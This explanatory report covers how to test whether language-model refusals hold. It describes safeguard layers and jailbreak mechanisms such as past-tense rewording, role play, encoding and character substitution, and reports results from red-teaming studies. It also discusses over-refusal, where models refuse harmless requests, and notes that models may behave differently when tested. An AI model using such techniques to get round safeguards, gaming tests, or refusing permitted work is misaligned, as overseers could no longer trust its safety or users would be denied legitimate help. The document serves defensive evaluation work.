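# Testing Whether Language Model Refusals Hold: Cross-Developer Evaluation with Unanticipated Prompts

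## What refusals are and why they fail on unfamiliar prompts

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The companies that build the leading models do not want them to answer every question. A person who asks a commercial chatbot for a synthesis route to a nerve agent, or for working ransomware, will normally get a short message declining to help or a notice that the service has stopped the conversation. Both are refusals, meaning replies or filter blocks that withhold the harmful help the person asked for. Developers test their refusals before release, but governments, customers and independent researchers also want to know whether the refusals hold when a request is worded in a way the developer did not anticipate.

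FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, took up that question in July 2026 with its AI Security Leaderboard. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks against flagship models from four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. According to the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the public and policymakers previously had only each developer's account of its own safeguards, and the leaderboard was meant to give them a measure they could check.

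### Where a refusal comes from

Safeguards are everything that prevents a model from giving harmful help, and current commercial models use several kinds at once. The oldest is safety training. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, including a good deal of chemistry, biology and code, in a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains the model further on ratings of its replies and on examples of desired behavior, including harmful requests paired with refusals. After that, the model tends to refuse requests that resemble those examples. It generates the refusal word by word, like any other answer, without any outside system intervening.

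Filters are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during a conversation and block what looks dangerous. When the cybersecurity classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. A tester who misses the notice could grade Opus 4.8's reply as if it came from Fable 5.

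Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers run monitors that check this reasoning and can stop the answer. Other monitors track the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, rather than its text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that do this and can cut off an unsafe answer partway through. When OpenAI previewed the model, it said that generation may pause in higher-risk cases while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation.

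Account controls apply to the person sending the messages. OpenAI runs automated checks across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and it reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities for trusted users. Anthropic similarly released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. The general public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners working on cyberdefence got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

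Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are therefore different deployed systems. A deployed system is the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) together with the safeguards a user meets. The safeguards can also depend on the access path, the route by which a tester reaches the model, because the developer's API (its interface for programs), its app and a cloud reseller may apply different ones. OpenAI's own jailbreak scores for GPT-5.6 come from the model without its full production safeguards, so they measure one layer of defence. Timm and colleagues tested models through the developers' APIs, including any extra defences the developers had put there, so their numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

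### The vocabulary of an attack

A test starts with a harmful request to which the tester has not yet applied any attack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets help the safeguards were meant to withhold. The attacker wants an answer to a prompt P but submits a modified prompt P′, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts the attack as successful if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that rely on the same mechanism, such as role play or text encoding.

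In a static attack, the tester fixes the prompts in advance and sends them regardless of the target's replies. In an adaptive attack, a person or program revises the prompts based on those replies. A program that rewrites a request without receiving the target's replies is therefore still running a static attack.

Baseline compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the tester asks directly, with no attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or requests for which an attack obtains harmful help. The tester has to state which, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the twentieth try. The grader is the person or program that decides what counts as harmful help. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request, and stricter safeguards usually cause more of it.

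### Why examples leave gaps

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) points out that no developer can put every rewording of a harmful request into the training set, so safety training depends on the model generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. Models often do generalise. For example, refusals learned in one language tend to carry over to others. But the fact that refusals hold under one kind of change is weak evidence that they will hold under another.

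In 2023, when the leading models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues proposed two mechanisms to explain why refusals fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, an attacker might add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that make it difficult to refuse. Because training penalises the model for ignoring harmless instructions, it becomes more likely to answer. As a control, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in one such attack. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful requests under the original attack and to none under the reversed version.

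Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand and answer some inputs that look nothing like its refusal examples. Encoded text was the clearest case. GPT-4 had evidently learned a common encoding during pretraining, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests under one attack that used it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable to this attack, giving harmful answers to 3% of the requests, mostly because it could not understand them.

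Training against a known family of attacks protected against that family and little else. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model. Wei and colleagues call this result "adaptive", though it takes the best of 28 static attacks for each request. The result is worse for the developers because the requests came from their own adversarial testing, and such examples had informed the safety training. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they inferred the mechanisms from behaviour, and they counted any on-topic reply as a success without scoring its accuracy.

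A year later Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that simply rewording harmful requests as questions about the past often got around refusals. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one up to 20 times, and counted a success if any reply was unsafe. The success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. The 20 tries account for some of that rise, but a single try reached 57%. With a different grader, the 88% became 65%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0% to 53%. Rewording into the future tense worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps the training sets held more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or perhaps the models treated questions about history as benign. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

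For testers, the most useful part of that work is its comparison of the past-tense attack with an older one, which appended machine-optimised strings to requests. The older attack succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with the newer GPT-4o. Under the same grader, the past-tense attack succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. A tester who used only the familiar attack would have reported that the problem was nearly solved.

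Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close the gap by training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and past-tense requests paired with refusals. When the refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero on requests that the extra training had not included. Over-refusal, measured on harmless questions about similar topics, rose from 3% to 22%, and it reached 61% when refusals made up 30% of the mixture. With 2% refusals, over-refusal was only 6%, but the attack still worked on 24% of requests. A developer can therefore close this kind of gap quickly once somebody has pointed it out, but the model will also refuse more harmless questions from ordinary users. The fix also doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmful requests reworded in some other way.

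### What developers have added since

These results come from old models, and for most of them safety training was the main obstacle to harmful answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's o1 models, which already had input filters. The filters blocked 78% of the direct requests on average and 27% of the past-tense ones, so they shared much of the weakness of the safety training they were meant to back up.

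The layers that developers have built since then address one of the two mechanisms better than the other. A separate classifier never has to be helpful, so an attacker cannot easily play helpfulness off against safety. Covering unfamiliar prompts is harder because classifiers also learn from examples. In August 2026, Anthropic described tuning its biology filters to avoid both blocking harmless questions and missing harmful ones, and said further research was needed to make them withstand jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a weak filter cannot flag text that it cannot decode. Checking the main model's own activations, or handing a paused reply to a larger reasoning model, looks like a sensible response to that warning.

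Developers now also search for unfamiliar attacks themselves. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that work across many requests. Anthropic allows a margin for error by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that prompts slightly past the boundary still don't produce dangerous output. When Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags routine coding requests more often, a tradeoff similar to that of the past-tense repair.

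*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on the 2023 explanation, using it to study attacks that a model resists one at a time but may not resist together. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

### Why direct questions reveal little

The simplest way to test a model's refusals is to make harmful requests directly and see whether it answers. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this model from the Chinese developer Moonshot answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under one reusable attack. Older studies show a similar pattern. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered one of 32 direct requests (3%) and Claude v1.3 answered none, so direct requests alone would have ranked the two models as nearly equal.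 But a role-play attack that worked on three quarters of requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude.

A test should still measure baseline compliance as a control. If a model answers a request without any attack, then an answer under attack shows nothing about the attack, and the developer may not have meant the model to refuse that request. A low baseline is also evidence that the model will usually refuse careless or curious users who don't try a second wording, but it is very weak evidence about users who do.

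### One answer or a whole domain

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak yields something that the classifiers block only out of caution, and a narrow harmful jailbreak yields only a specific piece of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Testers have to define "most"; the FAR.AI leaderboard requires more than three quarters.

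A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes more than one answer from the model. Somebody trying to produce a pathogen has to ask, fail in the lab, describe what went wrong and ask again. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work with the leading developers, Xander Davies defines universal jailbreaks as those that let a person carry out harmful processes requiring many exchanges with the model, rather than just elicit a single toxic remark. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks may need a new one at each step, and each failed attempt gives account controls another chance to detect them. Anthropic observes in its draft scale for jailbreak severity that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps.

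OpenAI builds its biological and chemical safeguards on the same reasoning. It worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer, because it expects a misuser to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, though it has an interest in the hypothesis being true, since its safeguards will sometimes fail. The hypothesis is weakest in cybersecurity, where one output can be all an attacker needs. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this by letting an assessor raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if it has produced, for instance, a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software.

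## Deciding what the test should establish

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model because the Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model, and that it had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. The company didn't dispute that the technique produced answers, but it did dispute that those answers amounted to a failure worth acting on, and there was no agreed standard for deciding that.

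Testers face the same problem on a smaller scale, and they should write down the claim before writing any prompts. Otherwise, they can too easily decide what counts as failure after seeing the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests safeguards, makes this the first of five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It suggests turning a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. A tester can check the requirement, whereas the rule only describes how users should behave. UK AISI also recommends stating which attackers the developer has in mind and what the developer is assuming.

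### What goes into the claim

Here is an invented example of a complete claim: "A person with $1,000, one ordinary API account and no training in chemistry cannot build a static attack that gets harmful help from this version of the model, as the developer's API serves it this week, on 54 or more of 72 held-out chemistry requests." Changing any part of this claim can change the result.

The first step is to specify the attacker's skill, budget and access. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a novice with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000 to spend. The claim should cover both expertise in the harmful field and skill at getting around safeguards, because an attacker may have one without the other.

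The test plan should define the harm domain more precisely than a label such as "cybersecurity" does. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses, such as building ransomware; high-risk work, such as developing exploits; low-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find; and benign uses, such as debugging. Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk group only as a safety margin, so a tester who counts every low-risk answer as a failure is testing something Anthropic never set out to guarantee. The choice of domain also affects how hard the test is. Davies, who works at UK AISI, described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

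The description of the system should include the model version, access path, settings and date. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks as single messages through the API, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and did not test the models as agents that carry out long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which pays people who report jailbreaks, covers the model only in the desktop version of the Codex coding product. A result from the API may not hold in Codex, and vice versa.

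Finally, the tester has to specify which attacks are allowed and what counts as failure. In the GPT-5.5 programme, a winning prompt must work from a clean chat and must not trigger moderation. The moderation condition makes the programme harder to win than a test judged only on the model's replies, but it also better reflects the situation of an attacker who wants to keep an account.

### A minimum bar

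FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, checks whether a developer has put in place defences that other developers already use against attacks that are easy to find. Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. A model falls short if any of these attacks can reliably get harmful help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

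One confirmed universal jailbreak is enough to show that a model has failed. Concluding that the model lacks known defences also requires comparing it with other models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks, and their developers have publicly described the kinds of safeguards they use. If every model had failed, the test would have shown that the attacks were strong, but nothing about any developer's engineering. Even with this comparison, a failure doesn't reveal which defence is missing, or whether the developer has it but hasn't applied it to explosives.

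Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 of more than 100 million possible attack combinations, and they write that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model.

Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, mainly because they judged a search against the live target affordable for a handful of prompts but not for many attacks over hundreds of requests. The omission suits a minimum standard, since a developer has no good excuse for failing to stop cheap, static attacks. But adaptive attacks are particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress, so the standard reveals least about the models that pass it.

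A pass on the Minimal Standard does not mean that skilled attackers will fail. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had already found one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, that jailbreak drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the comparison is imperfect.

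### A ranking

To rank models, a tester has to send them the same requests and attacks and grade the replies the same way. If the conditions differ, the tester has to work out which models benefit. For example, Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level but ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. These two models still did best, and the difference cannot explain their lead.

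A ranking also needs a test hard enough to separate the models. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol yielded a universal jailbreak, so the leaderboard cannot show which is more secure. If a ranking combines domains, the tester should decide how to weight them before seeing the results. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains, so whether it ranks higher depends on the weight given to biology.

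The top-ranked model may still be too dangerous to release. To judge whether it is, a tester needs an estimate of risk.

### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in the setting where people will use it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the top-level claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards will not cause more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. Expected harm is the size of the harm weighted by its probability.

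The argument starts with red-teamers trying to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered over time, then estimates how much that time would hinder a real attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 400 hours to have some chance of causing serious harm without the model, and 100 hours with an unguarded model. If the safeguards take 50 hours to evade, the total is 150 hours and the model is still a great help. If they take 350 hours, the total is 450 hours and the novice would do better without the model. The developer combines such times with an estimate of how long novices are willing to persist, and compares the resulting risk with the risk without the model's release.

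This requires much more evidence than a minimum bar does. The developer has to show that the requests represent what attackers would really ask, that the red-teamers are more capable than typical novices, and that the safeguards tested are no stronger than the ones users will meet. It also has to show that the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Account bans need a separate test. Clymer and colleagues propose letting red-teamers continue after an offence that would have got them banned, but adding the time needed to get a new account to their scores. A different team measures how long that takes.

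Safeguards can also weaken after release as people discover new attacks. The developer therefore has to keep testing, forecast the risk some way ahead (a month, in the example) and commit to fixing problems within that time. An outside tester can contribute red-teaming results but cannot make that commitment. The risk estimate relies on surveys of experts too, and a tester cannot use red-teaming to check whether those experts are right about how patient novices are.

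### GovAI's recommendations for biology

Developers could at least report their evidence in a common form. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes seven recommendations for doing this in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. They mostly concern what developers should do, so an outside evaluator can follow some much better than others.

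| Recommendation | Could an outside evaluator follow it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts | Yes, if other evaluators use the same benchmark |
| 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do | The first half, yes; the second half is difficult without an unrestricted model for comparison |
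| 3. Assess each major deployment configuration separately | Only the configurations the evaluator can reach |
| 4. Specify how requirements tighten as a model gives more biological help within a capability tier | No, though the evaluator can check whether the developer has done so |
| 5. Report how new findings change the assessment of the safeguards | Partly, by retesting; the developer's own review is internal |
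| 6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers | No |
| 7. Add compensating oversight where those programmes relax the model's restrictions | No, and the evaluator can rarely observe it |

The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The answer rate on safe prompts matters because a model could refuse every high-risk prompt simply by refusing everything. SecureBio tested the model before release, so its figures may not describe the deployed system.

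The other recommendations depend heavily on access. OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let the institute read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off selected safeguards so testers could examine the others. This access lets UK AISI compare a jailbroken answer with an unrestricted one and find out which layer of safeguards failed. An evaluator with an ordinary API account can do neither, and should claim only how easy the safeguards were to bypass in the configuration tested.

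### When a jailbreak counts as universal

Testers often define failure as finding a universal jailbreak, but they use the term in different ways. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal for a model if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain, which is 54 requests. Elsewhere they describe the threshold as greater than 75%, which would require 55. The difference would rarely matter, but testers should specify the exact threshold in a written claim.

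UK AISI focuses more on what the attacker can do with the answers. Davies considers harmful processes that need many exchanges, and expects the information to be accurate. The definition by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, is stricter about the replies, requiring that an automatic or trivially easy change to any question produce the same response that unrestricted access would give.

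Developers' bounty programmes have mostly used an all-or-nothing rule with a short list of questions. People invited by Anthropic to attack a prototype of its classifiers had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required one prompt to work on ten questions, and the GPT-5.5 programme required five. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and extended the programme to GPT-5.6, but described the test only as a "predefined biosafety challenge", without giving the number of questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, and gives no percentage.

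The table applies each rule to an invented example in which a jailbreak works on 43 of 72 chemistry requests (60%) and 58 of 72 cybersecurity requests (81%).

| Rule | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the requests in a domain | Not universal | Universal |
| Every one of the 72 requests | Not universal | Not universal |
| All of five questions drawn at random from the 72 | 7% chance of counting as universal | 33% chance |
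| All of ten questions drawn at random from the 72 | 0.4% chance | 10% chance |
| Unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours | Probably not universal | Depends on which requests failed |
| Supports a harmful process over many interactions | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Under FAR.AI's rule the model has a universal jailbreak, because qualifying in one domain is enough. If the tester pooled the two domains, the jailbreak's success rate would be 70% (101 of 144 requests), and it would no longer qualify. With a short list, the result under the all-or-nothing rule depends a good deal on which questions the developer picks, even though the rule looks much stricter. Cutting the list from ten questions to five more than triples the chance that this cybersecurity jailbreak works on all of them.

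The last two rows depend on which requests failed. Half of FAR.AI's requests in each domain are technical, with six for each of six subdomains. The 14 cybersecurity failures could therefore include all 12 technical requests about malware and network intrusion, in which case an attacker who needs help with either would get little. The 43 successes in chemistry could also include every step needed to make one weapon, and the 60% success rate would then badly understate the danger. To support a claim about a whole process, a tester has to take the model through it from beginning to end, including the follow-up questions a novice would ask when something goes wrong. For claims about breadth, testers need only publish the successes by subdomain, so that readers who prefer another threshold can apply it.

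## Writing harmful requests that developers have not trained on

The result depends on what the tester asks for, whichever claim the tester chooses. Some requests, such as one for a working synthesis route for a nerve agent, are harmful because the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it. Others ask for ordinary information and are harmful only because the person states a harmful purpose.

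### Harmful content and harmful purpose

A model should refuse if someone asks which ladder to buy for climbing through a neighbour's upstairs window to steal her jewellery. But the person can get the same advice by asking only which ladder reaches an upstairs window, which any hardware shop would answer and the model can answer without making a mistake. A test made up of requests like the first mainly measures whether a model reacts to a stated criminal purpose. It can also exaggerate how effective a jailbreak is, because one that merely hides the purpose will count as a success even though the reply contains only ordinary advice about ladders.

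FAR.AI had already tried to avoid this problem with an earlier public set of unambiguously harmful questions, *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found that attacks were less successful at getting harmful answers to these questions than to those in older sets. This would be expected if the older sets included questions that models had some reason to answer.

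Requests that state their purpose are still worth including because a tester can tell they are harmful without consulting a chemist, and a developer can't excuse an answer by saying that the question looked innocent. Technical requests are a harder test of the safeguards in one respect, because the danger isn't revealed in their wording.

### FAR.AI's two sets

For the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues built two sets of 180 requests: DeepHarm, whose requests are technical, and Propensity, whose requests have plainly harmful intent. Each set has 36 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak must work on at least 75% of all 360 requests to count as universal, so one that works on every request in one set must also work on at least half of the other.

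To build DeepHarm, the team wrote a short description and two example requests for each of 30 subdomains. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro then generated 15 candidates per subdomain, or 450 in all. In up to three further rounds, the same model removed filler, statements of intent and wording that suggested a legitimate use. The team wanted requests with few plausible innocent uses rather than the most catastrophic requests, which safeguards may detect more easily.

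Three other models then rated each candidate for technical viability and focus on misuse. The team used models with downloadable weights because proprietary models often refused to rate the requests. People reviewed the requests on which the three models disagreed and then picked six per subdomain.

The 180 survivors went to outside specialists recruited through two companies, one for weapons and one for cybersecurity. Two experts independently rated each request on three criteria:

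- whether it made scientific sense;
- whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns (dual-use information has both legitimate and harmful applications);
- whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its substance.

The third criterion is the ladder test. When a request fell short, the team revised it using the experts' suggestions. A tester who copies this procedure should have the revised wording rated again, since the changes can introduce new mistakes.

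The propensity requests had a lighter review. The team took chemistry, biology and cyber requests from a 2025 toolkit, keeping only those labelled maximally unsafe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected from these and wrote similar requests for the other two domains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini then helped the team find duplicates and technically unviable requests. No subject experts rated this set, because the harm was easier to see. It is also less certain that the requests from the toolkit are new to developers.

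Using a model to write requests is inexpensive, but one model had a large part in writing both sets. The requests may repeat its usual phrasing and miss dangerous topics on which it has little information. Raters can reject poor requests, but they are unlikely to notice which requests are missing.

### Where the experts disagreed

Experts largely agreed about the technical requests in biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber, but their ratings were more mixed in chemistry and explosives. Many procedures and materials in those two fields have industrial or educational uses, so a request that doesn't state its purpose can look legitimate to one expert and dangerous to another. In most cases, both experts still gave at least a medium rating for viability and misuse focus.

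Timm and colleagues give three reasons why a few doubtful requests should not affect their conclusions. First, the threshold is high enough that these requests cannot decide the result. Second, a jailbreak must also work on many of the Propensity requests, where the intent is clear. Third, when the team asked the four flagship models to label all 360 requests, including the doubtful ones, 1,439 of the 1,440 labels were "harmful".

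The first two reasons are fairly convincing, but the labels are weaker evidence. The team told each model that it was rating prompts for an AI safety benchmark, which may have led it to expect harm. The team also counted a blocked or refused attempt as a "harmful" label. Since the results cover only harmful requests, a model that labelled everything harmful would have done just as well. Mixing in legitimate industrial chemistry questions would have made the check more informative.

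### How requests stop being new

Contamination occurs when test items influence a model before the test. In a mathematics test, it may let a model recall an answer. In a refusal test, a developer may have trained the model to refuse published requests or tuned its filters on them. The model may then refuse those requests more reliably than new ones that are just as harmful. This need not involve cheating, since developers have good reason to use a public list of dangerous requests, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model handles requests that aren't on the list.

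*SSP-Bench* (2026) notes that models trained after a benchmark's release may have seen its items in pretraining. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. It adds that models can also gradually become specialised to a benchmark without anybody copying an item, because when many people try to improve on the same benchmark, they tend to keep the techniques that suit it.

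Running a test can also reveal its requests to the developer, which can log whatever a tester sends through its API. A private request may therefore be new to that developer only once. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem with a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to keep test questions hidden before the test. After ordinary API testing, it is safer to assume that the developer has the requests. Sharing a report can also reveal them. FAR.AI sent companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, which helps them repair their safeguards, but any requests in it are no longer held out.

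The main ways to keep requests new have different drawbacks.

| Method | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items private | Publication cannot put them into training data | Outsiders cannot check their quality, and developers can log them during a test |
| Write new items for each test | Developers cannot have trained on them beforehand | It takes a lot of expert time, and scores from different rounds may not be comparable |
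| Rotate the items, retiring some and adding others each round | No item stays in use for long, and outsiders can inspect the retired ones | The test may become easier or harder over time |
| Publish one set and keep a private twin | Developers can practise, and the tester can look for tuning | The comparison is misleading if one set is harder |

Gray Swan keeps the items behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes private testing through a trusted third party, which protects the items but creates bottlenecks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable items, regularly refreshed hidden items and dated releases, with periodic checks by people or against real tasks. This seems better for a refusal test than any single method, because the stable items show whether the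 test has become harder and the new ones show whether refusals extend beyond familiar requests.

The industry consortium MLCommons explains in its *Robust Assessment Standard* that the organisers of its AILuminate benchmark generated more than twice as many prompts as they needed, then divided them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. MLCommons says each test has 12,000 prompts per language. Developers may use the practice test while improving a system, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, and it should normally give about the same results as the official test.

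### Reading the gap between public and private scores

A tester can use a public set of requests and its private twin to check whether developers have tuned a model to the public set. The tester runs the same attacks on both sets in the same week, uses the same grader and subtracts the public attack success rate from the private one. If developers have tuned the model this way, attacks should work less often on the public requests. In an invented example, an attack works on 10 of 100 public requests and 25 of 100 private ones, so the gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

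Researchers applied this idea to mathematics in 2024 by writing GSM1k, a new set of problems matched in difficulty to a public benchmark. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), accuracy dropped by up to 13% for some model families.

A gap between the two sets can have causes other than tuning. The private requests may be easier for an attack to exploit, or they may include more topics on which the model is weak. A different writer may have phrased them to look less alarming. The grader may be more lenient on one set. If the tester ran the two sets months apart, the developer may have changed the safeguards in between.

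*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI company Scale AI, shows how differences in difficulty between public and private prompts can mislead testers. Scale AI published 500 adversarial prompts and kept others private. Its leaderboard uses both, about 1,010 in total. The models it tested in 2025 consistently gave less harmful help on the combined set than on the public prompts. Most of these models came out before the benchmark did, so tuning on its prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. More probably, the private prompts are easier to refuse. If so, a developer could tune a newer model on the public prompts, and it could then score the same on both sets. A tester looking for a gap would wrongly conclude that no tuning had occurred.

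One remedy is to measure the gap on an older model too, one that its developer finished before the public set came out. If attacks on the older model work on 40% of public requests and 46% of private ones, six points of the gap probably come from the requests themselves. Subtracting those from the newer model's 15-point gap leaves nine points that might reflect tuning. This correction is rough, partly because a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to show a gap. A better method is to write all the requests as one pool and split it at random into public and private halves, so that the halves differ in difficulty only by chance.

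The tester also has to report the scores for the two halves separately. Scale AI's leaderboard gives one combined score, which is less exposed to contamination than a score on public prompts alone, but readers can't use it to calculate the gap between the halves.

A check that takes less work uses a single published request. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by aithos, describes an experiment that gives each model 200 rewordings of a published prompt about insider trading, 100 times each. A model that refuses the original far more often than the rewordings may have learned the original's wording. But a rewording can also act as an attack, as the past-tense experiments showed, so this check alone cannot establish contamination.

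### Why harmful requests need harmless twins

A tester pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and checks that the model answers the harmless one. For example, a request for help spreading a toxin through a building's ventilation might be paired with a question about how ventilation engineers keep smoke out of stairwells. This check catches models that score well on harmful requests by refusing everything.

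Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed how large the error can be in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then under an attack that replaces letters with similar-looking characters. They measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. A model with a harm gap of zero refuses both kinds of request equally often.

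| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, under attack | Harmless, under attack | Harm gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 points |

Under this attack, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from their harmless twins, while Qwen mostly still did. Llama looks safer than Qwen only when the twins are left out. The result depends on the attack as well as the model. With a different set of substitute characters, Llama's harm gap was 18 points. Another model, Mistral 7B, refused every request in that second format because it could not read the text.

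When testers apply an attack to a harmful request, they have to apply the same attack to its harmless twin. If Zhang and colleagues had sent the harmless requests only in plain text, Llama would have appeared well calibrated, refusing 10% of them. They also recommend sending the attack's surrounding instructions with the request left in plain text. In some models, those instructions accounted for most of the lost harm gap.

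Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether models should refuse all disguised text. Such a policy may be sensible, because few legitimate users write that way, but a tester should then describe the model as refusing the format, since the result gives no evidence that it recognised the harm. The four models are also much smaller than commercial ones and have no production filters.

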